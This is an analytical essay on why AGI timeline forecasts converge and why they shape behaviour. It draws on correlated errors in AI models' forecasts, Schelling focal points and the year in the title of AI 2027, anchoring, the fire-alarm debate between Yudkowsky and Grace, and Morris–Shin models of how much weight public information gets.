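Forecasters can now also ask an AI model for a second opinion, and many may be asking the same few models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus whose answers were already known. Spiro measured each error as the model's probability minus the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 would mean the errors were unrelated and 1 that they rose and fell together perfectly. The correlation hardly changed when Spiro left out questions whose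 answers the models had probably seen in training.

Averaging helps much less when forecasters make the same mistakes. If *n* forecasters have errors of the same typical size and a correlation of *r* between each pair, their average is only as good as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasters. For the three models, this comes to about 1.2. The formula also applies to people, so the average of a thousand forecasters whose errors have a correlation of only 0.1 is about as good as the average of ten independent ones.

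But the figure of 0.77 exaggerates how much the models have in common, because every forecaster's error depends partly on the outcome, which is the same for all of them. Suppose two people answer questions that turn out "yes" half the time, and each privately tosses a coin to decide whether to say 40% or 60%. Their forecasts are independent, yet their errors have a correlation of 0.96, because both are too low whenever the answer is "yes" and too high whenever it is "no". Spiro contrasts the models' 0.77 with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but the human figures come from other research. Individual Metaculus users answering the same 568 questions would be a fairer comparison.

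The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. They may have learned some of this bias from people. On questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release, Metaculus users tended to overestimate in the same subjects as the models, and on technology both were about 25 points too high. This comparison is only suggestive, because it covers just five subjects, with 16 questions on technology.

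If AI models repeat the opinions in their training data, they could add to the double counting of timeline forecasts. A model trained on thousands of posts about AGI may answer with a blend of the dates in them. Someone who hears "2032" from three colleagues and then from a model could be hearing the same forecast four times, even though the model's answer sounds independent.

Spiro also looked for signs that Metaculus users had begun to follow AI models, using 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT came out. The users' forecasts did move toward the models' answers, but no more than one would expect from people learning what was going to happen. This is very weak evidence that they weren't copying the models, because the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The "after" forecasts also began in February 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out and before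 any of the three models in the study had been released.

The Metaculus community was also much more accurate than all three models, so its members would have had little reason to copy them. Forecasters have more reason to defer to a model that is better than they are, so as models improve, individual forecasts could become more accurate but less independent of one another.

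## What is a focal point, and how did 2027 become one?

People can also settle on the same date without copying anyone's forecast. A focal point is an option that people converge on without any agreement, because each expects the others to notice it. The year 2027 looks like an example. The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, and some readers took the year in the title to be when its authors expected AGI. But the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, already had a median forecast of 2028, and his co-authors' medians were later.

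### Meeting in New York

The economist Thomas Schelling introduced focal points in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. A later edition, Schelling (1980), describes a puzzle he tried on an informal sample of people in New Haven, Connecticut. They had to choose where and when to meet somebody in New York City on a certain day, with no prior arrangement and no way to contact each other. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

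People choose the booth mainly because the other person will probably be there. Each person has to guess where the other will go, knowing that the other is trying to guess the same thing about them. They need a place so obvious that each can count on the other to think of it, even if they would rather wait somewhere else. What is obvious depends on who they are. Schelling suspected that the result reflected where his respondents lived. They were from New Haven, and trains from there arrive at Grand Central.

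It also helps if the option is the only one of its kind. In another puzzle, people had to find each other using a map with one house and many crossroads. All eleven people who chose the house met, while the four who chose crossroads went to four different ones. A single year has the same advantage over a phrase like "the early 2030s", which leaves several years to choose from.

People will even accept a focal point they don't like. Schelling had pairs of players choose one of five letters, with prizes only if both chose the same one. One player proposed R, and then the organiser stopped all communication. For some of the players who received this proposal, R was worth $2 and another letter was worth $5. Eight out of nine of them still chose R. They might have preferred a different letter, but they couldn't tell their partner which one.

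### Naming a year

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, ran a more careful version of such puzzles. They asked one group of people to write down any year they wished. They paired each member of another group with an unknown person in the room, and told them to try to write the same year as their partner. Geurts (2015), in *Common salience*, lists the most common answers:

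| Free choice | Share | Trying to match | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 8.0% | 1990 | 61.1% |
| 1990 | 6.8% | 2000 | 11.1% |
| 2000 | 6.8% | 1969 | 5.6% |

If we picked two people at random from the first group, the chance that both had written 1971 would be less than 1%. In the second group, the chance that both had written 1990 would be about 37%.

The experiment was probably run in 1990. Gächter, Starmer and colleagues (2021), in *Social closeness can help, harm and be irrelevant*, later gave the matching task to officer candidates in the Swiss army. In 2016, the most common answer was 2016, given by 48% of those paired with a stranger and 65% of those paired with a classmate. The next year, the most common answer moved to 2017 because that was now the current year, and 61% of both groups gave it.

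The same effect appears when people are asked to name a day of the year. *Incomplete Information in Repeated Coordination Games* (Rasmusen, 2017) reports that 6% of Mehta and colleagues' participants named 25 December when they could choose freely, and 44% did when they were trying to match each other's answers.

Many people can therefore agree on a date without evidence for it. Agreement among 61% of forecasters on a year for AGI would be striking if they had chosen independently, but if they had been trying to match each other's answers, we would learn only which year they found obvious.

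However, 1990 was just as easy for the first group to think of, and only 6.8% of them wrote it. A year's prominence made a large difference only when people had a reason to match each other's answers. Anyone who calls 2027 a focal point for AGI forecasts therefore has to explain what forecasters gain by giving the same year as everyone else.

Geurts summarizes the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's objection that it isn't strictly rational to choose an option because it stands out. I have a reason to write 1990 only if I expect you to write it, but you have a reason to write it only if you expect me to, and so on without end. Most people in the matching group evidently got past this regress. Geurts replies to Gilbert that people's reasoning is limited, and that it is rational for them to take each other's limits into account.

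### How the scenario got its year

In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote a blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like", which described the next five years of AI. Much of it came true, which gave people a reason to take the sequel, *AI 2027*, seriously. He and Eli Lifland started the first draft in early 2024. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had been 2027 since December 2022, so the draft originally matched the lead author's median.

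In February 2025, two months before publication, Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028, mainly because of an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing about the gap between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work. The scenario kept its 2027 date. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal year, and that it "would be annoying to change". Lifland gave a similar account in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, saying that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work because the team finished its timelines forecast late in the project.

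The choice resembles Schelling's game with the letter R. AI 2027 could tell only one story, but its authors had different medians, 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. The draft already used 2027, and all of them thought it was at least close to the most likely year. Unlike Schelling's players, they could discuss the choice for as long as they liked, but to pick another year they would have had to argue for it and rewrite the draft.

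The authors disclosed in the scenario's first footnote, quoted in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, that their medians were somewhat later than the dates in the story, which showed "something like our mode". Alexander subtitled his announcement "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated" and suggested reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, meaning he saw about a one in five chance of things going even faster.

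But people repeat titles much more often than footnotes. Anyone who recommended or criticised *AI 2027* had to mention the year, even if they left out the median. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario got about as much attention as he would have expected in the best tenth of cases. He thought the name was one reason so many people focused on the timelines. Some fixed on 2027 exactly, and others were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the authors' median.

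The year 2027 was also familiar before *AI 2027* came out. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) had called AGI by 2027 plausible, and Anthropic had mentioned the year to the White House a month before the scenario's release. *AI 2027* gave people who had already heard the year a detailed story to attach to it.

### Later, then earlier again

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published their medians often enough to show what happened next. These are for AGI, which they define as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

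| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The April 2026 dates are approximate, because the AI Futures Project wrote only that both medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

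Some of the forecast changes in 2025 came from criticism. A reader named Peter Johnson and the blogger titotal found faults in the timelines model the team published with the scenario. In July, Lifland added two years to his median, partly because of the corrections. He added another two in November, after seeing early results from a new model. Kokotajlo wrote that month that events seemed to be going somewhat more slowly than in the scenario.

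The team released its new AI Futures Model in December 2025. In January 2026, several newspapers and magazines reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his predicted date. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". He had moved to a later date, but the Project's *Clarifying* post lists three errors in the coverage.

Some articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Several compared the old mode with a new median, or with the new model's prediction with every input set to its median. Articles also presented the date on the model's website as Kokotajlo's, although the website explained next to the graph that it came from Lifland's inputs.

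These errors make the change look much larger than it was. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to December 2030, or about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of that year. Measuring from his old mode of 2027 makes the change look like about three and a half years, and also mistaking Lifland's January median for Kokotajlo's makes it seven and a half. The modes had moved less than any of these figures. Lifland told AXRP that the most likely year was still around 2028 or 2029 for both of them, and that he believed Kokotajlo still put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at about 20%.

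The Project accepted part of the blame because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It changed the website to show Kokotajlo's inputs by default and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword.

By April, both forecasters had moved their dates earlier again, for AGI and for the Automated Coder, their milestone for automating software engineering. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved the Automated Coder dates again:

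| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The August dates are based on AI development going as fast as technically feasible, so they leave out the chance that governments or companies deliberately slow it down. Kokotajlo's median was now in 2027, but for a different milestone from AGI. In the scenario, AI gets close to fully automating coding in early 2027, so even this forecast was later than the scenario's timeline.

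Most of the new reasoning in August was about "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. The simplest version of the method assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimate of the current uplift was 2, and he thought an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20, so the uplift minus one would have to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings. At five months per doubling, the Automated Coder would arrive in 21 months, in May 2028. At three and a half months per doubling, it would arrive in November 2027.

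The doubling time is hard to estimate. Surveys of Anthropic's employees put the uplift at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The team adjusted this to three and a half months because one of the models in the period was unusually far above the trend. Kokotajlo then settled on five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who thought it was longer.

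Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree more than their medians suggest. In August, Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. A headline that attributed a single year to both of them would be misleading, whichever year it used.

In October 2026, after forecasts had shortened twice, an article still presented the January figure as current. The scenario's year and the story of its postponement had both spread further than the corrections.

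### Focal point or anchor?

An anchor is a number that pulls people's estimates toward it, even if it has nothing to do with the question. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked them to estimate it. The median estimate was 25% for people who had seen 10 and 45% for people who had seen 65, and nobody gained anything by matching anyone else's answer.

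People would behave differently depending on whether 2027 is a focal point or an anchor. If it is a focal point in Schelling's strict sense, people name it because they expect others to, and they would switch to 2030 if they learned that everyone else had. They needn't believe in either year. If 2027 is an anchor, it also affects what people privately believe, even when they think nobody around them has heard of the scenario. The effect would usually be partial, so someone who would otherwise have said 2045 might say 2040.

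Forecasters don't seem to gain by matching each other on 2027, because they want to be right. A forecaster who says 2027 because others do will be just as wrong as they are if AGI arrives in 2040. Gächter and colleagues found that even a small reason to prefer something else can destroy a focal point. They asked pairs of people to pick the same slice of a pie with one white slice and two others. When every slice paid 30 francs, between 46% and 67% of people chose the white one. When the white slice paid 30 and the other two paid 35, pairs matched hardly more often than chance.

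An AGI forecast can bring social rewards immediately, but the reward for being correct may be decades away. At a company where everyone expects AGI within three years, a person who says 2060 will have to explain why. But 2028 or 2029 would probably be just as acceptable as 2027, so this pressure favours early dates in general rather than 2027 in particular.

People do gain by matching when they choose what to discuss. A critic who spends weeks on a scenario wants others to have read it, and a journalist wants a date that readers will recognise. Organisations that have to work together also need a common date to plan for, even if their staff have different median forecasts. For these purposes, 2027 comes close to a focal point in the strict sense. People can say "later than 2027" as easily as "in 2027", so the date's prominence doesn't show that anyone expects AGI then.

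Published forecasts haven't converged on 2027. Metaculus' date for strong AGI moved further away from it the year *AI 2027* came out, and in the spring of 2026 the LEAP panel's medians were still at least twenty years later than 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who had more reason than anyone to stand by the year in their title, both moved away from it within months.

None of this rules out anchoring, since the LEAP experts might have named even later dates if they had never heard of 2027. The best evidence for anchoring is probably the press coverage in January, when journalists measured Kokotajlo's new forecast against 2027, although his median had never been 2027 since the scenario's publication. But that coverage only shows how journalists described the change, and we don't know what they or their readers came to expect.

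Lifland's forecasts are another possible example. His median fell from 2038 to 2031 during the fifteen months he worked on a story set in 2027, and he recalls that one drop, in mid-2024, came at least partly from being around people with shorter timelines. An anchor could have had this effect, but so could deference or hearing good arguments every day. For the later drops, he cites AI models' scores on a test of research engineering and the results of the team's forecasting model. Influence also went the other way, as his work with Jurkovic helped move Kokotajlo's forecast to 2028.

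The same problem applies to readers of the scenario, who may shorten their timelines because its arguments persuaded them rather than because its date anchored them. A fair test would give half the readers the original and the other half the same story with every date moved ten years later, then ask both groups privately for their median forecasts. Any difference would come from the dates alone. Until someone runs such a test, the evidence that 2027 has anchored people's forecasts will remain weak, and much weaker than the evidence that it has shaped what they talk about.

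### The label "AGI" and METR's chart

The term "AGI" fits Schelling's strict definition better than 2027 does. People who write about AI timelines benefit from using the same word as everyone else, because others can then find their forecasts and compare them. The AI Futures Project has a more exact term for its own milestone, "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", but hardly anyone would search for that name, and the project still writes "AGI" on its graph of how its forecasts have changed.

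The term "AGI" is focal because it is widely known, and people can use it without agreeing on what it means. Two forecasters who both say "AGI by 2030" may mean different things by "AGI", but an audience may easily think they are making the same forecast.

METR's chart of time horizons is a more complicated case. It stands out among dozens of benchmarks because it expresses progress in hours of human work, which anyone can understand, and forecasters who use it can compare their assumptions directly. But they would have a good reason to use it even if no one else did. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project still considered it the best single piece of evidence for predicting when AI will automate coding.

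By August, Lifland and colleagues were describing "huge weaknesses" in forecasts based on the time-horizon trend. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about how much the trend will speed up, which can change the predicted date enormously. The team therefore added two other methods, one based on coding uplift and one on AI companies' revenue. To their surprise, all three gave similar dates.

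The other methods agree with the chart, which there would be no reason to expect if it were only a focal point. This is some reassurance that the chart hasn't badly misled forecasters, although the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods. The chart's popularity still has a drawback, because many forecasts can move at once whenever METR revises its measurements, as it did before the April update.

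## Why can a public event change what people do when it tells them little that is new?

People who act on a forecast about AI often need others to act too. A company that pauses its research alone may only lose its lead, and if a government regulates alone, the work may move abroad. An investor in a young AI company usually depends on later investors to keep it going, and an employee who speaks up alone is easy to ignore. These people therefore have to predict each other's actions as well as AI progress. A public event can change what they do by changing what they expect each other to do, even if they learn nothing new about AI from it.

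Some responses don't depend on what other people do. A student who expects AGI soon can choose a different degree regardless, and has no reason to wait for a public event.

### Ten researchers who already agree

Suppose ten researchers at an AI company are each privately convinced that AGI is near, and each wants to move to safety work. The company will set up a safety team if at least six of them ask for one. Everyone who asked then gets a place, worth 1 point to them. If fewer than six ask, there is no team, and those who asked lose 2 points because their managers now doubt their commitment. Anyone who stays quiet gets 0 points either way.

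Let *p* be the chance that at least five of the other nine will ask. The expected value of asking is *p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 2, or 3*p* − 2, so it is worthwhile only if *p* is more than two thirds. The researchers rarely discuss AGI with each other, and each puts *p* at 30%, so nobody asks. Even a researcher who saw a secret test result and became certain that AGI was near would still put *p* at 30% and stay quiet.

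Then the chief scientist tells the whole staff at a meeting that AGI is near. The ten researchers already thought so, but now each has watched the other nine hear it. If this raises everyone's *p* to 80%, all ten ask and they get their team. Ten private emails with the same message would probably have had less effect, because no researcher would have known that the others had received one.

Even common knowledge doesn't guarantee action. If each researcher expects the others to ignore the announcement, *p* stays low and nobody asks, so their expectations prove correct. Either outcome, nobody asking or everybody asking, can persist, and the meeting only gives the group an occasion to move from one to the other.

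### The smoke-filled room

In 1968, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in questionnaires while smoke poured into the room through a vent. 75% of the students who were alone reported the smoke, but only 10% did when they sat with two actors who ignored it. In five of eight groups of three real participants, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make people cough. If each person had acted as they would have alone, at least one would have reported it 98% of the time.

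In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, bases an argument about AGI on this experiment. He explains the students' behaviour as pluralistic ignorance, in which worried people try to look calm while they check how others are reacting, and each mistakes the others' pretence for real calm. He argues that a fire alarm gets people out of a building mainly by creating common knowledge. Everyone hears the alarm and knows that the others hear it, so nobody has to worry about looking foolish for leaving. The alarm has this effect even though he considers it weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, and can't recall one that turned out to mean a real fire.

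The students who hadn't reported the smoke gave a different explanation. They said they had decided it wasn't from a fire, according to the original report, which Grace (2021) quotes in a reply to Yudkowsky. Many thought it was steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two thought it was a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. In an earlier experiment by the same psychologists, people responded less to an emergency that others also knew about, even though the others couldn't see what they did, which fear of embarrassment can't easily explain. The students may have taken other people's calm as evidence that there was no danger.

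If a worker privately expects AGI within five years but hides it, a public event can change what they do just by making it safe to speak openly. If their colleagues' calm has persuaded them that AGI is far off, the event also has to change their forecast.

The smoke experiment also may not apply when people can clearly see the danger. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a meta-analysis that found the presence of others did not inhibit people from helping in violent or dangerous emergencies, and could even make them more likely to step in. In CCTV footage of public aggression from three countries, bystanders intervened in nine out of ten incidents. The experiment is therefore a better comparison for AI while people still disagree about whether there is any danger.

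### Why Yudkowsky expects no alarm

Yudkowsky was answering people who thought AGI was too far away for useful safety work and proposed to start once it was clearly close. He gives five reasons against waiting:

1. A distant deadline can still require work today. The computer scientist Stuart Russell compared AGI to aliens who are due to land in thirty years. We would start preparing now, or at least draw up a schedule of what to start when.
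2. Breakthroughs often look decades away shortly before they happen, even to the people who make them. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and helped achieve it two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, three years before he produced one.
3. The people who know most determine when a breakthrough happens. Someone with average knowledge will find the problem baffling right up to the end, because they haven't seen the leading project's latest ideas.
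4. Researchers' tools improve. Yudkowsky estimated that by 2017, one graduate student could do in a week anything that the whole field had been able to do with neural networks five years earlier. How hard AI research feels today is therefore a poor guide to how hard it will be in ten years.
5. Most confident forecasts don't come from a model of AI progress at all. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of famous researchers to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively suggested emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything and scoring 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of understanding what a pronoun refers to. The best score had been 50% to 60%, and within months a new program reached about 70%.

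From this he concludes that people will be able to argue about every sign of AGI until AGI itself is running. Impressive results in AI are particularly easy to dismiss, because the first tasks machines master tend to be ones whose difficulty people had overestimated. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned something about AI, but also that a computer could play great chess without much general ability. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, was more significant because its methods were more general. But he couldn't prove it, and anyone could answer that Go had been easier than it looked. So even someone convinced by such a sign couldn't count on everyone else being convinced.

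The historical examples are weaker than the rest of the argument, because Yudkowsky chose cases where the experts were too pessimistic. AI experts have also famously been too optimistic. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Yudkowsky accepts that people who say "fifty years" are sometimes right, and claims only that they would feel just as sure if the breakthrough were two years away. His complaint about missing models also applies to forecasts that AGI is near, as he acknowledges. This complaint is weaker now than in 2017, because forecasters have published detailed models and METR has measured time horizons, though nobody knows how well these predict AGI.

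Yudkowsky also offers a test for people who say they are too uncertain to act. Suppose you give AGI a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years, and everyone else on Earth gives it the same chance and agrees on the right policy in response. If you would then act without hesitating, he says, your present hesitation isn't really about when AGI will arrive.

Yudkowsky's test works well for anything you can do by yourself, such as spending a few hours thinking about a research problem. But when an action depends on others joining in, doubt about whether they will can be a good reason to wait. Each of the ten researchers would fail the test, since they would all ask for the safety team if they knew the others agreed, but with *p* at 30% they were still right to stay quiet.

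### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, who runs the AI Impacts surveys, argues that few dangers have a fire alarm and that people usually manage without one. She doesn't claim that AGI will have one.

Even real fire alarms often fail to move groups. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, then readily obeyed a person in a vest. Ten people died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store, all in the restaurant, where customers were reportedly reluctant to leave before finishing their meals or paying. Grace isn't sure how well supported that explanation is. But if people sometimes ignore alarms, someone who hears one can't be certain that everyone now considers it acceptable to leave, so the alarm doesn't make that common knowledge.

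Grace thinks fire alarms work in more ordinary ways. They wake people up, the noise is unbearable, and an employer or university may insist that everyone go outside. An alarm also gives nervous people something to point to besides their own judgement. She thought there was already plenty of evidence about AI that people could use this way. In 2021, a worried researcher could say "have you seen GPT-3?" instead of just saying that AI seemed frightening.

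In her account, concern usually builds up through conversation. For example, somebody asks whether anyone else can smell something, another person agrees, and a third gets up to look. The first person to leave risks embarrassment but makes it a little easier for the next. She points out that scientists worried about genetic engineering and the ozone layer, and governments acted to protect the latter, without any single event that convinced everyone.

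Whether a group can begin to act this way depends on how many others each person needs to see act first. Suppose ten employees are deciding whether to say in public that AGI is near. The first will do it alone, the second if one other person has, the third if two have, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. All ten will eventually speak without any alarm. Now suppose the second employee needs two others instead of one. The first speaks, nobody follows, and an observer might conclude that nine out of ten employees aren't worried. Grace's description fits the first group and Yudkowsky's fits the second, even though only one employee differs between them.

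Her reply also implies that it may be a mistake to wait for an AI breakthrough to act as a fire alarm by itself, because people designed fire alarms, agreed on what they mean and wrote rules for responding to them. She suggests that a warning about AI from a famous scientist such as Stephen Hawking is more like an alarm than AlphaGo's victory was, because the scientist, rather than the listener, takes responsibility for judging the danger.

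Grace also questions whether the groups in the smoke experiment were making a mistake. Three people who each doubt that a sign means danger have more evidence between them than one person does, so they may reasonably do less about it. The smoke was in fact harmless. But this defence works only if the three share what they think. If each is copying the others' silence, the group may have no more evidence than one person.

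### What happened after 2022

No achievement since then has settled the argument about when AGI will arrive. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving among the abilities that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, and notes that when AI achieved them, most people didn't take them as signs. It suggests that an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad could serve as an alarm if people widely agreed beforehand on what this would mean. AI models reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, in a year when most well-known forecasters were moving their AGI dates later. Even in October 2026, the researchers in the Cybernews poll were divided over whether AGI already existed or still required a fundamental breakthrough, which is the kind of disagreement Yudkowsky expected.

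Yudkowsky was less successful in predicting what people would be willing to say. He thought it would become acceptable to suggest that AGI might be ten years away only when the signs were blatant, very near the end. Hinton was already saying 5 to 20 years in May 2023. Yudkowsky also expected prestigious heads of AI research groups to keep writing articles against worrying about extinction, even when AGI was almost complete. But in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He was partly right, because other prominent researchers still dismissed the danger, but he seems to have been wrong about the companies nearest to AGI.

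Concern seems to have grown more in the way Grace describes. Some people saw ChatGPT's release as at least a partial alarm, but months of argument, open letters and individuals risking their reputations followed. The extinction statement was also close to a deliberate alarm, since the Center for AI Safety wanted it to create common knowledge of experts' concern.

But when a fire alarm goes off, everyone knows to leave the building, and the statement didn't give people a comparable action to take. Readers learned that many experts were worried, but not what those experts would do next or when. Developers kept training larger models, and by late 2026 people were still arguing over calls for a pause. Grace may therefore be right that concern can grow without an alarm, but the action that follows may still come too late.

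### How much weight a public date gets

When people want to be right and also to match each other, they give public information more weight than its accuracy justifies. In *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris and Shin (2002) derived the size of this extra weight. They had central banks and financial markets in mind, but their model applies to any decision of this kind. Economists call such a model a beauty contest, after John Maynard Keynes, who compared investing to a newspaper competition in which readers win by choosing the faces that other readers choose.

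Suppose many companies each choose a year by which to be ready for AGI. Being ready too early or too late costs them money, and so does being out of step with suppliers and customers. All of them have read the same public report, and each has also done its own private research. The model needs three numbers:

- *a* is the precision of the public report, meaning 1 divided by the variance of its error.
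- *b* is the precision of each company's private research.
- *r*, between 0 and 1, is how much a company cares about matching the others instead of being right.

A company that cared only about being right would put a weight of *a*/(*a* + *b*) on the public date and *b*/(*a* + *b*) on its own. This gives its best estimate of when AGI will arrive. But because it also wants to match the others, its best plan is:

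plan = (1 − *r*) × (its estimate of the arrival year) + *r* × (its estimate of the average plan)

Now suppose every company puts a weight of *w* on the public date and 1 − *w* on its own research. The errors in their private research are independent, so across many companies they cancel out, and the average plan is *w* × (public date) + (1 − *w*) × (true year). No company knows the true year, so each uses its own estimate instead. A company's private research therefore affects its plan directly, through its estimate of the arrival year, and indirectly, through its estimate of what others are planning. Together these have to add up to the weight of 1 − *w* that we started with:

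1 − *w* = [(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *w*)] × *b*/(*a* + *b*)

Solving for *w* gives:

*w* = *a*/(*a* + *b*(1 − *r*))

If the report and the private research are equally precise (*a* = *b* = 1) and *r* is 0.8, the weight on the public date is 1/1.2, or 0.83, compared with 0.5 if people cared only about being accurate.

Suppose the report names 2030 and one company's own research points to 2040. The company's best estimate is 2035, but it will plan for a date between 2031 and 2032. It expects other companies' research to point to 2035 on average, so it expects their average estimate to be halfway between that and 2030, or mid-2032. It expects those companies to think that everyone else's estimates are in 2031. Each further guess about others' guesses brings the date closer to 2030, because the public report is the only thing that every company knows the others have seen.

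Nobody in this example is irrational or gullible. The company still expects 2035 and would say so in an anonymous survey, so anyone who inferred its timeline from its plans would be wrong by more than three years.

This extra weight is harmful if the public report is wrong, because everyone shares its error. Morris and Shin showed that a more precise public report can even leave people further from the truth on average. They also warned that people who give their own information little weight have less reason to gather it. A few well-known AI timeline forecasts could therefore discourage others from doing their own research, though nobody has tested this.

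Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, a comment with the same main title as the original article, replied that public information nearly always helps in this model. Making the report more precise does harm only if *a*/*b* is less than (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*), which is never more than 1/8. A poor report can still be worse than no report at all, but only if *a* is less than *b*(2*r* − 1). For *r* = 0.8, that means a report less than 60% as precise as one company's own research. These are the average squared errors of the companies' plans when *b* = 1 and *r* = 0.8:

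| Public report | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Precision 0.3 | 1.36 |
| Precision 1 | 0.72 |
| Precision 1, if companies cared only about accuracy | 0.50 |

The companies overreact to the report whose precision is 1, but they still do better than they would without it. Svensson thought central banks' forecasts easily pass this test, because central banks put far more work into them than any single company puts into its own. A careful public forecast of AGI might pass too, since few companies have good evidence of their own, but it is more doubtful that a year people remember from a headline would.

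In a reply under the same title, Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) accepted Svensson's conclusions but pointed out that the required precision is high when *r* is close to 1. They also noted that the original model assumes independent errors. If companies already share a flawed conventional wisdom, a public report based partly on the same ideas will reinforce it. In some cases a central bank could do better by publishing a less precise estimate that doesn't share the market's mistake. This objection seems especially relevant to AI timelines, because so many people get their private opinions from the same few forecasters.

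People who expect others to overreact may keep information to themselves. Murayama (2025) shows that in some networks, a person on the edge would rather withhold a signal than let the people at the centre respond to it too strongly, even when publishing it would be better for the group. An AI researcher with an alarming but doubtful test result might reason the same way, though this is only a guess.

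The effect reverses when people gain by being different. Morris and Shin found that in such cases people give too much weight to their private information. For example, a donor looking for neglected safety research has less reason to fund a project once everyone agrees it is urgent. Yudkowsky uses this as another argument against waiting for common knowledge, because the most useful early work may no longer be neglected by then.

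No one has measured *r* for companies or governments preparing for AGI. The model shows how a public date could affect plans more than beliefs, but we can't use it to estimate how large this effect has been for any real date.

### When expectations change the arrival date

People's responses to a forecast can also change the date AGI arrives. A forecast is self-fulfilling if those responses make it come true, and self-defeating if they prevent it from coming true.

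A forecast can speed up AGI and still be wrong. Suppose AGI will arrive in 2040 if everyone expects 2040, and each year people cut from their timelines attracts enough investment to bring AGI four months closer. If everyone comes to expect 2031, nine years earlier, AGI will arrive in 2037. If shorter timelines instead lead to regulation that delays AGI by four months for each year cut, it will arrive in 2043.

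An expectation of AGI in 2031 can come true only if the response is much stronger. This could happen if AGI required a huge investment that paid off only when many companies joined in. Companies would build what AGI needed if they all expected it in 2031, but not if they all expected it in 2050. Either expectation could then prove correct, just as the ten researchers could be right to expect that everyone would ask or that nobody would.

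Moore's law is the best-known example from technology. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later cofounded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. From the 1990s, chipmakers and their suppliers published joint roadmaps of what each new generation of chips would require and when. A company that makes chipmaking machines wants its next model ready when its customers build their next factories, so both benefit from a shared schedule. The industry's use of such schedules is well documented, and Moore came to describe his law as more or less self-fulfilling, but we can only guess how much slower progress would have been without it. Expectations also couldn't have kept the doublings going unless they were physically possible.

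AI companies are now spending amounts that make sense only if they expect a great deal from the technology. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending between them that year, compared with about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Growth like this can make a large difference to timelines that depend on computing power. If a dollar buys 40% more computing power each year and spending stays the same, the amount that companies buy per year will take about seven years to grow tenfold. If spending also rises by 80% a year, roughly the planned increase from 2025 to 2026, it will take two and a half years.

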